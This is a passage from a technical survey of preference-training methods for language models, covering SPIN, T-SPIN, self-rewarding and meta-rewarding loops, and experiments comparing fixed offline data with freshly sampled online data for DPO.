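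The other explanation is a mismatch between training and generation. SPIN rewards an answer for becoming more probable than it was under π_t, but the model samples answers according to their current probability. Wang and colleagues found that nearly half of the training samples had higher rewards but lower log-probabilities.

Their method, T-SPIN, drops the reference policy and adds a third answer y_0, written by the initial model before any self-play:

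L_T-SPIN = −log σ( α log π(y_d|x) − α log π(y_m|x) ) − w · log σ( α log π(y_m|x) − α log π(y_0|x) )

In the first term, the dataset's answer is preferred to the current model's. In the second, the current model's answer is preferred to the initial model's, which still provides a training signal when the first term provides little. In the main runs, α was 1, and w was 0 in the first round and 0.1 afterwards.

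T-SPIN's average score rose every round, from 39.75 after the first to 43.47 after the fifth. Removing the second term lowered the final score to 41.79, which suggests both changes helped. Supervised fine-tuning scored 40.65 with the same 50,000 answers and 42.01 with 200,000. SPIN's final score was again almost the same as that of supervised fine-tuning on the same data, while T-SPIN's was clearly higher.

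Two of the ten tasks account for 88% of T-SPIN's total gain over the starting model. Scores rose from 25.9% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 2.8% to 31.1% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. The second term also removes SPIN's natural stopping point. Even if a model matched the data perfectly, training would generally still push it away from its initial answers, on the unchecked assumption that later answers are better.

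### Self-rewarding models

A judge that improves along with the model might avoid limiting how much the model can improve. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* by training Llama 2 70B to both write answers and judge them.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" first fine-tuned its base model on two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a collection of human-written conversations. One set had 3,200 prompts with good answers, and the other had 1,630 examples of grading. The researchers made the grading examples by having a fine-tuned model grade several human answers to a prompt, and kept its written evaluations only where its scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. The self-rewarding loop therefore begins with a judge that has already learned from human preferences.

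The grading prompt shows the model a question and one answer, and asks it to add up points:

- one point if the answer is relevant, even if incomplete
- a second if it covers a substantial part of the question
- a third if it answers the basic question usefully
- a fourth if it is complete, well organised and written as an AI assistant would write it
- a fifth if it is expert, engaging and closely tailored to the user

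The model writes a short justification and then the total score. The prompt's wording greatly affects the model's accuracy as a grader. With this prompt, a version of the model that had not been trained to grade agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. With another five-point prompt, which described the scores as separate quality levels, it agreed on 26.6%.

In each round, a frozen Llama 2-Chat model writes new prompts. The current model writes four answers to each prompt and grades each answer three times, and the average grade becomes the answer's score. DPO then trains the next model on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, leaving out ties.

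The first of the paper's three iterations is supervised fine-tuning, so only two are preference training, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.94% after the supervised step, 15.38% after the first preference round and 20.44% after the second. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model from each preference round beat its predecessor, by 55.5% to 11.7% and then 47.7% to 12.5%, with the rest ties. These were good results for an open model in early 2024.

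However, the AlpacaEval figures are raw win rates, and the average answer length rose from 1,092 to 2,552 over the same period. Yuan and colleagues note that length may explain part of the improvement. They also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and found the same trend. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two preference rounds.

More unusually, the model's grading also improved, with agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% after the supervised step to 80.4% and then 81.7% in the preference rounds, which contained no grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is one more instruction to follow, so a model that follows instructions better also grades better. But the human-ranked grading examples had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, so the preference rounds contributed three of the 16.6 points gained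 overall.

### Meta-rewarding: grading the grades

If self-rewarding training mainly improves a model's answers, its grading may not keep up. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University therefore trained the model to grade better as well. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave it some initial training in grading, and ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. The model wrote seven answers per prompt and graded each one 11 times.

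For each prompt, the method selects the answer whose grades varied most. The same model, acting as a meta-judge, compares written evaluations of that answer two at a time, in both orders. In each comparison, it picks the evaluation that applies the grading rules more accurately. An Elo-style calculation then ranks the evaluations from these results. The best and worst form a preference pair for training the model as a judge, alongside the usual pairs of answers for training it as a writer.

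The researchers also controlled length when choosing answers. Among answers with scores close to the best, they chose the shortest, and among those close to the worst, they rejected the longest. They applied the same kind of length control to a self-rewarding baseline, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of training the judge.

The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and two measures of agreement with GPT-4. The "fixed pairs" are 170 pairs of answers from the starting model, the same for every judge. For "own pairs", each judge ranks seven answers from the starting model, and GPT-4 checks whether the top-ranked answer beats the bottom-ranked one.

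| Round | Win rate, self-rewarding | Win rate, meta-rewarding | Fixed pairs, self-rewarding | Fixed pairs, meta-rewarding | Own pairs, self-rewarding | Own pairs, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% | 22.9% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| After grading practice | 25.5% | 25.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 55.2% | 60.1% |
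| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 52.7% | 55.1% | 54.9% | 61.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 55.7% | 58.6% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 53.0% | 57.4% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

Meta-rewarding finished with a win rate four points higher, but it is hard to attribute this to a better judge. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and the two methods were less than a point apart after the third. Most of the lead appeared in the fourth round, when both methods trained only the writer, with different length-control settings. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, meta-rewarding scored 29.1% and the other method 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

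The agreement figures are mixed too. On the fixed pairs, the final meta-rewarding judge was 1.5 points better than the starting model, which is less than the sampling error of nearly four points for 170 pairs. On their own pairs, the two final judges were practically equal.

Judge training stopped after two rounds because the meta-judge had become badly biased. It preferred the evaluation with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. It also increasingly favoured whichever evaluation came first. Training on its choices taught the judge to give higher grades, raising the average from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Most answers then scored near the maximum, so the grades no longer separated them well. This is one way self-rewarding training can stall over repeated rounds.

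### Can the loop keep climbing?

Yuan and colleagues describe a possible "virtuous circle", each step of which needs its own evidence. A model can judge answers better than it can write them, so its own judgments can improve its writing. Better writing then brings better judging, so the next round can start from a higher level.

The loop can work even if the first step holds in a slightly weaker form, because the model only has to rank its own answers better than chance. If 60 of 100 labels are right, the pairs still favor better answers on average. The gains in open-ended chat suggest that the labels were at least this good. The gap between judging and writing is also one proposed explanation for why on-policy training helps in general.

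Results in mathematics are less encouraging, since grading a solution may require solving the problem. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead. Yuan and colleagues also attribute their weak results in mathematics to having few reasoning tasks among their starting prompts. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of the prompts from that of the difficulty of grading.

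The best evidence for the second step is that agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, a modest gain over two rounds with one model. The self-rewarding baseline in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* provides a second test because it had no judge training during the four rounds. Its agreement with GPT-4 fell from 56.5% to 53.0% on the fixed pairs but rose from 55.2% to 64.4% on its own pairs. The second measure is closer to how the loop uses the judge, but each judge selects the pairs it is tested on, so its score could rise because it selects pairs with more obvious differences. Agreement with human rankings also rose at first in those experiments, especially under meta-rewarding, but the improvement did not last into the later rounds.

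Even if both steps hold, improvement can slow after a few rounds. The self-rewarding baseline gained 3.5 points of win rate in the second round, 4.5 in the third and 0.6 in the fourth. Yuan and colleagues expect the improvement to level off in realistic settings.

A writer and a judge with the same weights also tend to share the same mistakes, which better grading prompts do not fix. If the model has learned a false date for a battle, it will write that date and may also mark it as correct. Averaging 11 grades reduces random variation, but does not remove an error that appears in all 11. The existing results are good evidence that a few rounds can improve chat answers when the judge has been trained on human-labelled examples, but weak evidence that a loop can keep improving by itself.

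### What the 2026 guarantees cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, set out to explain the success of these loops mathematically. All of their theorems use a simplified reward, which is the log-probability that the current model gives to the answer:

r_t(x,y) = log π_t(y|x)

No grading prompt is involved. With this reward, an exact round of KL-penalised training gives

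π_(t+1)(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp( log π_t(y|x) / β ) = π_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

At β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. If three answers start at 50%, 30% and 20%, they move to 66%, 24% and 11% after one round, and to 87%, 11% and 2% after two. Exact updates never change the order of the answers, so the most likely answer becomes more likely whether or not it is right. This can make sampled answers more accurate when the most likely answer is usually correct.

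Fu and colleagues measure the starting model's uncertainty with κ₀, the average over prompts of 1/π_0(y*|x), where y* is the model's most probable answer. If y* has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.0035%, and κ₀ is about 28,500. They prove that, in a worst case, after one round of training on n examples, the model still gives y* a probability of at most 50% on a share of prompts that is at least of the order √(κ₀ · log|Π| / n), where |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from. The more uncertain the starting model is, the more data it therefore needs to reduce this share in one round.

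For T rounds, they bound the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, that share is at most

1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most probable answer and the second most probable, and c is the lowest probability that any model in the run assigns to its most probable answer on any prompt. The second term in the bracket shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model, and that this explains why self-rewarding works.

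The definition of c weakens that conclusion considerably. Because c is a minimum over all prompts and all rounds, including the starting model, 1/c is at least κ₀. The first term in the bracket is therefore at least as large as the second, so extra rounds can at most halve the bracket. A poor starting model still makes the bound worse by lowering c.

The larger limitation is that the theorems concern the model's confidence in its own most probable answer, not human preferences or correctness. A prompted judge can reverse the model's initial ranking by giving a highly probable answer a low grade, but the log-probability reward cannot. Fu and colleagues defend using this reward by citing experiments in which log-probability rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. The theorems are relevant to methods that use such rewards, but they do not explain the results of Yuan and colleagues,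 whose model wrote out a grade for each answer.

### The contrast with Go and chess

SPIN trains a model against copies of itself. Chen and colleagues name AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go the same way, as an inspiration. But in Go, the rules determine who won, so the labels remain equally reliable however strong the players become. A stronger opponent also makes each win more informative.

SPIN trains the model to distinguish the dataset's answers from those of its previous version, so it always labels the dataset's answer as the better one. Once the model writes better answers than the dataset's, these labels favor the worse answer. In self-rewarding training, the model grades its own answers. As its writing improves, it may produce answers that exploit its biases as a judge, such as a bias toward length, and there is no external standard to correct the grades.

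The closest equivalents in language are tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests. The label "correct" for these tasks means the same thing however good the model becomes, although faulty reasoning can lead to a right final answer. Most requests to a chatbot, such as to write a letter of condolence or explain a contract, have no such check.

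## Controlled comparisons of fixed and fresh data

Iterated training differs from ordinary offline DPO in several ways, any of which could raise the win rate. Three rounds use more labels and more updates than one, often with a different judge, and the later responses come from a newer model. To isolate the effect of fresh responses, an experiment has to keep the loss the same and change only which model generates the responses, or when.

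### A simulated judge and equal KL budgets

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an early and unusually thorough controlled comparison of fixed and fresh data in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They trained every policy in their main comparison with the IPO loss, either offline or fully online. The policies were T5 models with 770 million parameters, very small by current standards.

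The preference labelling followed the gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model stood in for human opinion and relabelled the dataset. The offline policy trained directly on those labels. For the online policy, the researchers fitted a 770-million-parameter proxy preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label the policy's new samples. Online training therefore had no extra information about preferences. Its labels were probably worse, because the proxy made mistakes that the golden model did not.

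Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and pairs from Chatbot Arena. They scored each policy by its win rate, according to the golden model, against a fixed policy that had trained online with the golden model as its judge. They plotted this score against the KL divergence from the starting policy to compare runs that had moved equally far.

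Win rates on all four datasets rose and then fell as the divergence grew, the usual pattern of over-optimisation. The online policies generally won more often at a given divergence. Their peak win rates were also higher, by a large margin for summaries and helpfulness and a smaller one for the other two datasets. Tuning cannot explain the online policies' advantage, since the offline results pooled runs with three learning rates, three regularisation strengths and two training lengths, while the online runs used a single setting.

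However, this comparison at equal KL divergence ignores the extra compute that online training uses to fit a preference model and generate new responses for every update. The evaluation prompts also came from the training set, so the results do not show how either kind of policy handles new prompts.

### Replaying the online data in another order

One possible explanation is that an online run trains on a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair that an online run generated over 4,000 updates, each on a batch of 32 prompts. Training a second policy on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, apart from small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware.

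They then shuffled the pairs. The second policy now saw the same prompts, responses and labels as the online one, but a pair written by the nearly finished policy might come first and one written by the starting policy last. On three of the four datasets, this did little better than ordinary offline training, but on Chatbot Arena it came close to the online result. Performance dropped noticeably only when pairs moved far from their original places, so the usefulness of a pair depended on roughly when the policy saw it.

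The advantage of online sampling over shuffled data also depended on the loss. The researchers repeated the test with a simpler loss that raises the probability of the winning response in each pair and ignores the losing one. Online training still beat ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, but the shuffled data now worked about as well as online sampling. One possible explanation is that a model can learn to imitate good answers in almost any order, while lowering the probability of bad answers helps most when the current model is likely to write them.

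As policies grew to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data shrank considerably on two of three tasks. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank more slowly. The effect of data order may therefore be partly a limitation of small models, but the experiment cannot show whether it disappears in much larger ones. The shuffled dataset is also useful only for diagnosis, because collecting it requires doing the online training first.

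### Why better responses did not close the gap

Tang and colleagues tested whether poor responses in the fixed dataset explained the weak offline results. They replaced those responses with ones from the final online policies, which had high win rates, and used the golden model to label the new pairs. Training offline on these pairs improved the original starting policy only slightly, and its win rate stayed low.

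This contradicts the theory behind IPO, whose exact optimum should improve on the policy that generated the data. The theory assumes that this policy gives every possible response a nonzero probability. A highly trained policy concentrates on a narrow set of responses, most of which the starting model would rarely generate.

Results from further datasets supported the same conclusion. Pairing a response from the starting policy with one from the online policy at step 800 worked better than pairing responses from steps 800 and 4,000, even though the second pairing contained better answers. Having at least one response close to what the model already wrote helped most, while a larger difference in quality within a pair did not help by itself.

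The original dataset was hard to beat for the same reason. Before any preference training, the researchers had fine-tuned the starting policy on both responses from every pair, so the "offline" data already resembled the policy's own outputs. Pairs written by unrelated models would resemble those outputs less, so a developer who downloads such pairs might see a larger gap between fixed and fresh data than the researchers found here.

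A policy can classify a preference pair by picking the response whose log-probability has risen more relative to the starting policy. Offline policies reached 60% to 70% accuracy on the fixed dataset this way, while online policies stayed just below 50%, no better than guessing. The online policies still wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, classification accuracy had little correlation with win rate, so improving a policy's accuracy would probably not have improved its answers.

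The log-probabilities help explain this. In every run, the winning responses in the fixed dataset became less probable, and their probability fell most in offline training. IPO, like DPO, allows this. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and a fixed dataset may contain no comparison that shows whether those are any good. In online training, those responses soon appear among the samples, where the judge can compare them.

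Lanchantin and colleagues, however, saw no substantial drop in the log-probability of chosen responses when they trained a larger model on mathematics with online and semi-online DPO. Adding a loss term to raise those probabilities did not help.

### How often the samples need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues compared fixed and fresh data using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model more than ten times the size of Tang and colleagues' main policies. Lanchantin's offline baseline also used the model's own responses, so the comparison measures the value of refreshing those responses but cannot show how they compare with responses from another model.

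For mathematics, a program checked answers to problems from the NuminaMath collection against known solutions. For chat, the prompts were 1,000 real user requests, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B chose the best and worst responses. In the table, GPT-4-1106 is the GPT-4-Turbo version of the AlpacaEval judge, and the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
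|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 32.0% | 21.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 38.2% |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – | – | – |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 61.1% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| DPO, refresh every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7% | 58.5% | 60.7% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 62.8% | 60.1% | 50.4% |
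| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 59.1% | 55.0% | 54.3% |

The column headings in the paper's main chat table are in the wrong order, so online DPO's Arena-Hard score under GPT-4-1106, 60.1%, appears as its AlpacaEval score under GPT-4o. A later table gives the AlpacaEval score as 62.8%.

Offline DPO improved on the starting model, especially in chat, but every method with refreshed samples did better. On Math500, refreshing the samples every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update, since the 0.2-point difference is far smaller than the standard errors of 1.2 points. Offline DPO also scored lowest among the trained models on AMC23, a third mathematics test, though the standard errors of four to seven points are too large to rank the others.

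In chat, refreshing the samples every 10 updates recovered nearly all of online DPO's advantage on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, however, it scored 43.0%, closer to offline DPO's 38.2% than to online DPO's 50.4%. Refreshing every 5 updates scored 49.8%. Light shuffling also did no harm in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Together, these results show that samples need to be recent but not exactly current. How recent depends on the task, and in chat, refreshing only every 100 updates was too infrequent for stable training.

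The chat runs give a cleaner comparison than the mathematics runs because they all kept the reference policy fixed and used the same learning rate and the same β for DPO. In the mathematics runs, the reference moved along with the generator for online and semi-online DPO but stayed fixed for offline DPO. Part of the five-point gap on Math500 may therefore come from the weaker constraint of a moving reference rather than from fresher samples.

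The chat result may depend on the small number of prompts. A run could last 1,500 updates, or about 47 passes over the 1,000 prompts, so an offline run might still be learning from the starting model's responses long after they had stopped being informative. A larger set of prompts would need fewer passes, and the offline method might do better. The reward model also gave higher scores to long answers. The researchers tried to limit this bias by choosing checkpoints on length-adjusted reward, and the benchmark partly corrects for length, but neither removes every bias that the reward model and the benchmark's judge might share.

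Gains did not always transfer between tasks. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and math prompts gave 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o, so one model could achieve most of the gains on both tasks. The experiments used only one starting model, and the reported standard errors do not cover differences between training runs.

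### Models that learn more from someone else's responses

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already had extensive preference training before these experiments. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) included weaker starting models and found that fresh data can be worse than fixed data. They ran two rounds of DPO with every combination of fixed and fresh responses. The fixed responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models, ranging from GPT-4 to open models with 7 billion parameters. The preference model PairRM labelled both the fixed and the fresh pairs.

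The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. "Fresh" means a batch sampled from the model at the start of the round.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| Fixed | – | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| Fresh | – | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
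| Fixed | Fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| Fresh | Fixed | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| Fresh | Fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% | 5.8% |

Llama-3 gained more from fresh data every time, while Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B did better with fixed data. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, gained most from fixed data in the first round and from its own responses in the second. Training it in this order beat two rounds of fresh data by 14 points.

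Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. A weak model rarely writes good answers, so it learns little about them from comparisons between its own samples, and varied responses from other models help more. Once it writes reasonably well, the quality of the responses matters more than their variety.

They tested this by also training Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama responses added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 from UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on it added only 3.0 points, while the Llama responses added 8.6 and Zephyr's own added 12.5. At that point, Zephyr gained more from its own responses than from those of a slightly stronger model, which is some of the best evidence that a model's own samples have value beyond their quality.

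The resulting rule is to have the judge compare the model's responses with the dataset's and train on whichever wins more often. Llama-3's own responses won 62% of these comparisons at the start, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. Across five models with three starting points each, the rule picked the better source 14 times out of 15. However, many of those choices were between models that had win rates below 10% and differed by only a point or two, so the tally is weaker evidence than it looks. The results also depended on the loss. With SLiC-HF, a different pairwise loss, a round on fresh data after one on fixed data cut Llama-3's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

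The results in *InCo-DPO* (2025) fit the same rule. Mistral-Base improved more when trained on pairs generated by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than on its own. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which were already instruction-tuned, Qwen's pairs worked less well than the models' own. Replacing weak responses with ones from Qwen changes both their source and their quality, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

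### Mixtures, larger datasets and better tuning

Developers can combine fixed and fresh data. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) compared DPO training of two 8-billion-parameter models on three equally sized datasets: UltraFeedback pairs, pairs written by the starting model, and an equal mixture of both. A single strong reward model labelled all the pairs.

Overall, training on only the dataset's responses and training on only the model's own responses gave almost the same results. On UltraFeedback prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.9% with the dataset's responses, 27.3% with its own and 29.4% with a mixture of the two. A Tülu 3 model that had only had supervised fine-tuning reached 14.2%, 15.2% and 20.6%, respectively. The paper's headline gain of 6.03 points from mixing matches the average over two datasets for the Tülu model alone. Llama's average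 gain over the same datasets was about three points.

The overall difference was small, but some tasks showed larger ones. Trained on its own responses, Llama did 5.7 points better on mathematics prompts and 7.0 better on coding, but 2.9 worse on creative writing and 3.3 worse on personal recommendations. These are subsets of one benchmark, so the smaller differences may be noise. Creative tasks may have done worse because they benefit from a wider range of styles than one model produces. But variety alone was not enough, since sampling at higher temperatures, which makes a model's responses more random, slightly lowered the win rate. Keeping only the best 40% of the dataset's pairs before mixing raised the win rate further.

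Li and Khashabi sampled the model's own responses only once, so their "on-policy" training is what Lanchantin and colleagues call offline. Li and Khashabi's finding that it barely beats a public dataset therefore does not contradict the large benefit of refreshing samples *during* training. The two papers also show how much prompts, reward models and training settings matter. Both trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on a single set of its own samples, but they differed in these other choices, and one reached 27.3% on AlpacaEval while the other reached 53.2%. That difference is nearly as large as the one between offline and online DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment.

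More fixed data can also make up for a lack of fresh data. Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-2b on 10,000 fixed pairs, which raised its score on a modified, easier version of Arena-Hard from 8.8 to 12.7. Training the resulting model on another 10,000 pairs sampled from it raised the score to 14.6, while training on 100,000 fixed pairs instead gave 14.9. Training longer on the same small dataset soon stopped helping, so the benefit came from more pairs and not just more updates. Fresh pairs were several times as efficient here, but a developer who can download a large dataset may not need them. The comparison is loose because PairRM labelled the fresh pairs, while people and GPT-4 models labelled the fixed ones.

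Careful tuning strengthens the offline baseline as well. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each of eight losses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the four losses that compare responses directly raised the Arena-Hard score from 2.6% to between 19.0% and 21.5%. The four that score each response separately reached 13.5% to 17.3%. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the two groups overlapped. Offline training can therefore improve a model substantially, and switching from DPO to a similar loss is unlikely to add much. The comparison used only fixed data, and the paper cautions that its conclusions do not automatically apply to online training.

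### Moving the reference instead of the data

If online runs update the reference policy and offline runs keep it fixed, some of the apparent benefit of fresh data may come from updating the reference. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) provide the most direct evidence for this in *Humanline*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, GRPO and KTO (a loss that learns from single responses marked good or bad), using the same prompts, reward model and number of examples offline and online. With the standard methods, AlpacaEval win rates were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high after online training as after offline training.

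They then made two changes to offline training without changing the data. After computing the loss at each update, they reset the reference to the policy from before that update. They also clipped each token's probability ratio between policy and reference to the range from 0.22 to 4.48 before using it in the loss. With both changes, all three methods matched their online versions. Resetting the reference produced most of the improvement, but without clipping, offline training still fell short of online training.

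This result weakens any claim that fresh responses are necessary. The modified offline GRPO was also faster than online GRPO. It took about twice as long as the ordinary offline version, while online GRPO took more than 12 times as long. Liu and colleagues derived the changes from a theory of how people misjudge probabilities, but the experimental result does not depend on that theory being right.

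In mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and sampled 64 times as much data every 64 updates. Ordinary GRPO then did significantly worse than the fully online version. With the modifications, it matched the fully online version at 59.3% on Math500 after 1,600 updates. Resetting the reference at every update made training collapse here, but resetting it every 12 to 24 updates worked. The method therefore needs less frequent sampling, but its reset interval has to be tuned for each task.

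Liu and colleagues divided their fixed data into quarters by how probable the responses were under the starting model. Training on the least probable quarter, where the typical probability per token was between about 36% and 70%, gave clearly worse results. As in Tang and colleagues' failed attempt with better responses, offline training worked poorly on text that the model was unlikely to write.

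## Why fresh samples might help when no human data is added

Some online runs have an obvious advantage. Guo and colleagues' judge, for example, was much larger than the policy and could supply knowledge the policy lacked. But online training also outperformed offline training in Tang and colleagues' experiments, where the proxy preference model had learned only from the comparisons used to train the offline policy.

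*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is odd that fresh samples would help without new human data. By the data processing inequality, a reward model can lose information about people's preferences that was in the comparisons it learned from, but it cannot add any. Sampling from the policy adds none either, since no person has judged the new responses. An offline method trains on the comparisons directly, so it should do at least as well as one that uses a reward model and fresh samples.

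### The argument for a tie

The argument needs five premises:

1. Both learners get all their information about human preferences from the same comparisons.
2. The policy and the reward model can express the same preferences, including the correct ones.
3. The comparisons single out one best fit.
4. Both kinds of training find that fit.
5. Both methods pursue the same objective, and it is the one by which people judge the results.

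Under idealised versions of these premises, Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods return the same policy. The derivation of DPO showed that a policy's log-ratios define a reward function for which that policy is optimal. If a separate reward model is chosen from the same set of functions as these implicit rewards, and both are fitted to the same data, they differ by at most a constant for each prompt. Reinforcement learning on the reward model therefore ends at the same policy that DPO finds.

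A similar argument applies to SPIN. With a linear loss and samples from the current model, pushing down the model's own answers has no effect on average, because the probabilities always add up to one:

Σ π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = 0

This version of SPIN therefore makes the same average update as supervised fine-tuning. The proof does not cover the logistic loss that SPIN usually uses, but the result is consistent with the small differences that Li and colleagues measured between the two methods.

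Online training often outperforms offline training, so at least one premise must fail in practice. The proposed explanations differ mainly in which premise they reject.

### Coverage: responses missing from the data

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the comparisons determine a single best fit. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, of which A and B are sensible and C is gibberish. The reference policy gives A and B about 50% each and C one chance in a million, so the dataset compares only A with B. People's choices imply that A should be 1.5 times as probable as B.

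A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% fits these comparisons perfectly, but so do policies that give them 54%, 36% and 10%, or 6%, 4% and 90%. The DPO loss is identical in all three cases because it depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. The last policy has a KL divergence of about 12 nats from the reference, but this does not affect the loss, which is computed only on responses in the dataset.

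RLHF computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so if the policy starts to write C, C appears in those samples and the penalty rises. A reward model with bounded scores also limits the damage. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy can raise C's odds against another response by a factor of at most e¹⁰, about 22,000. Even if the reward model wrongly gave C a score of 1 and every other response a 0, C's probability would reach only about 2%.

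In the general result, DPO needs global coverage, meaning that no policy gives any response more than C_glo times its probability under the reference. RLHF needs this only for policies within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the reference, where R is the largest score the reward model can give. The final DPO policy falls short of the optimum by at most the order of C_glo · √ε, where ε is the average squared error of the learned rewards on the reference policy's responses. The bound for RLHF replaces C_glo with the smaller constant that covers only the policies within that KL limit.

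The negative half of the theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that some policy fits the data well and is arbitrarily bad elsewhere, but not that gradient descent would find it. Song and colleagues also show that, in a model with linear features, DPO can raise the probability of the best response even when it is absent from the data, while lowering the probability of every response in the data. The falling log-probabilities that Tang and colleagues observed may therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on how well the model generalises.

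Song and colleagues tested the idea by building HyPO, which trains with the DPO loss on fixed pairs and uses fresh, unlabeled samples only to compute the KL penalty. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 28.4% to 30.7%. Fresh samples can thus help without labels by showing where the policy has drifted. HyPO still scored below PPO on the summaries, so coverage does not seem to account for PPO's whole advantage over DPO.

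### Judging can be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues prefer an explanation that drops the premise that both kinds of training find the best fit. Suppose people prefer answers that cite a source. A reward model only has to learn to check for a citation. A policy writes one token at a time, so it has to learn how each token changes the chance of a citation later.

Say the reference policy goes on to cite a source in 60% of the answers it starts with "According" and 10% of those it starts with "The". A citation earns a reward of 1, and β is 1. Before rescaling, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each opening word by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's possible continuations:

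"According": 0.6 · e + 0.4 = 2.03

"The": 0.1 · e + 0.9 = 1.17

The odds of "According" against "The" must therefore rise by a factor of 1.73. This factor depends on the reference policy's probabilities as well as on the rule, and the policy needs one at every point in every answer. DPO has to learn all these factors from the comparisons, while RLHF learns the rule from the comparisons and then finds the factors by trial and error. In principle, a computer could calculate them from the reward model without sampling, but this would be far too slow for long texts.

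A reward model and a policy of the same size can represent equally complicated functions, so size alone gives neither an advantage. The explanation relies on neural networks tending to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. RLHF then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, while DPO searches among all policies.

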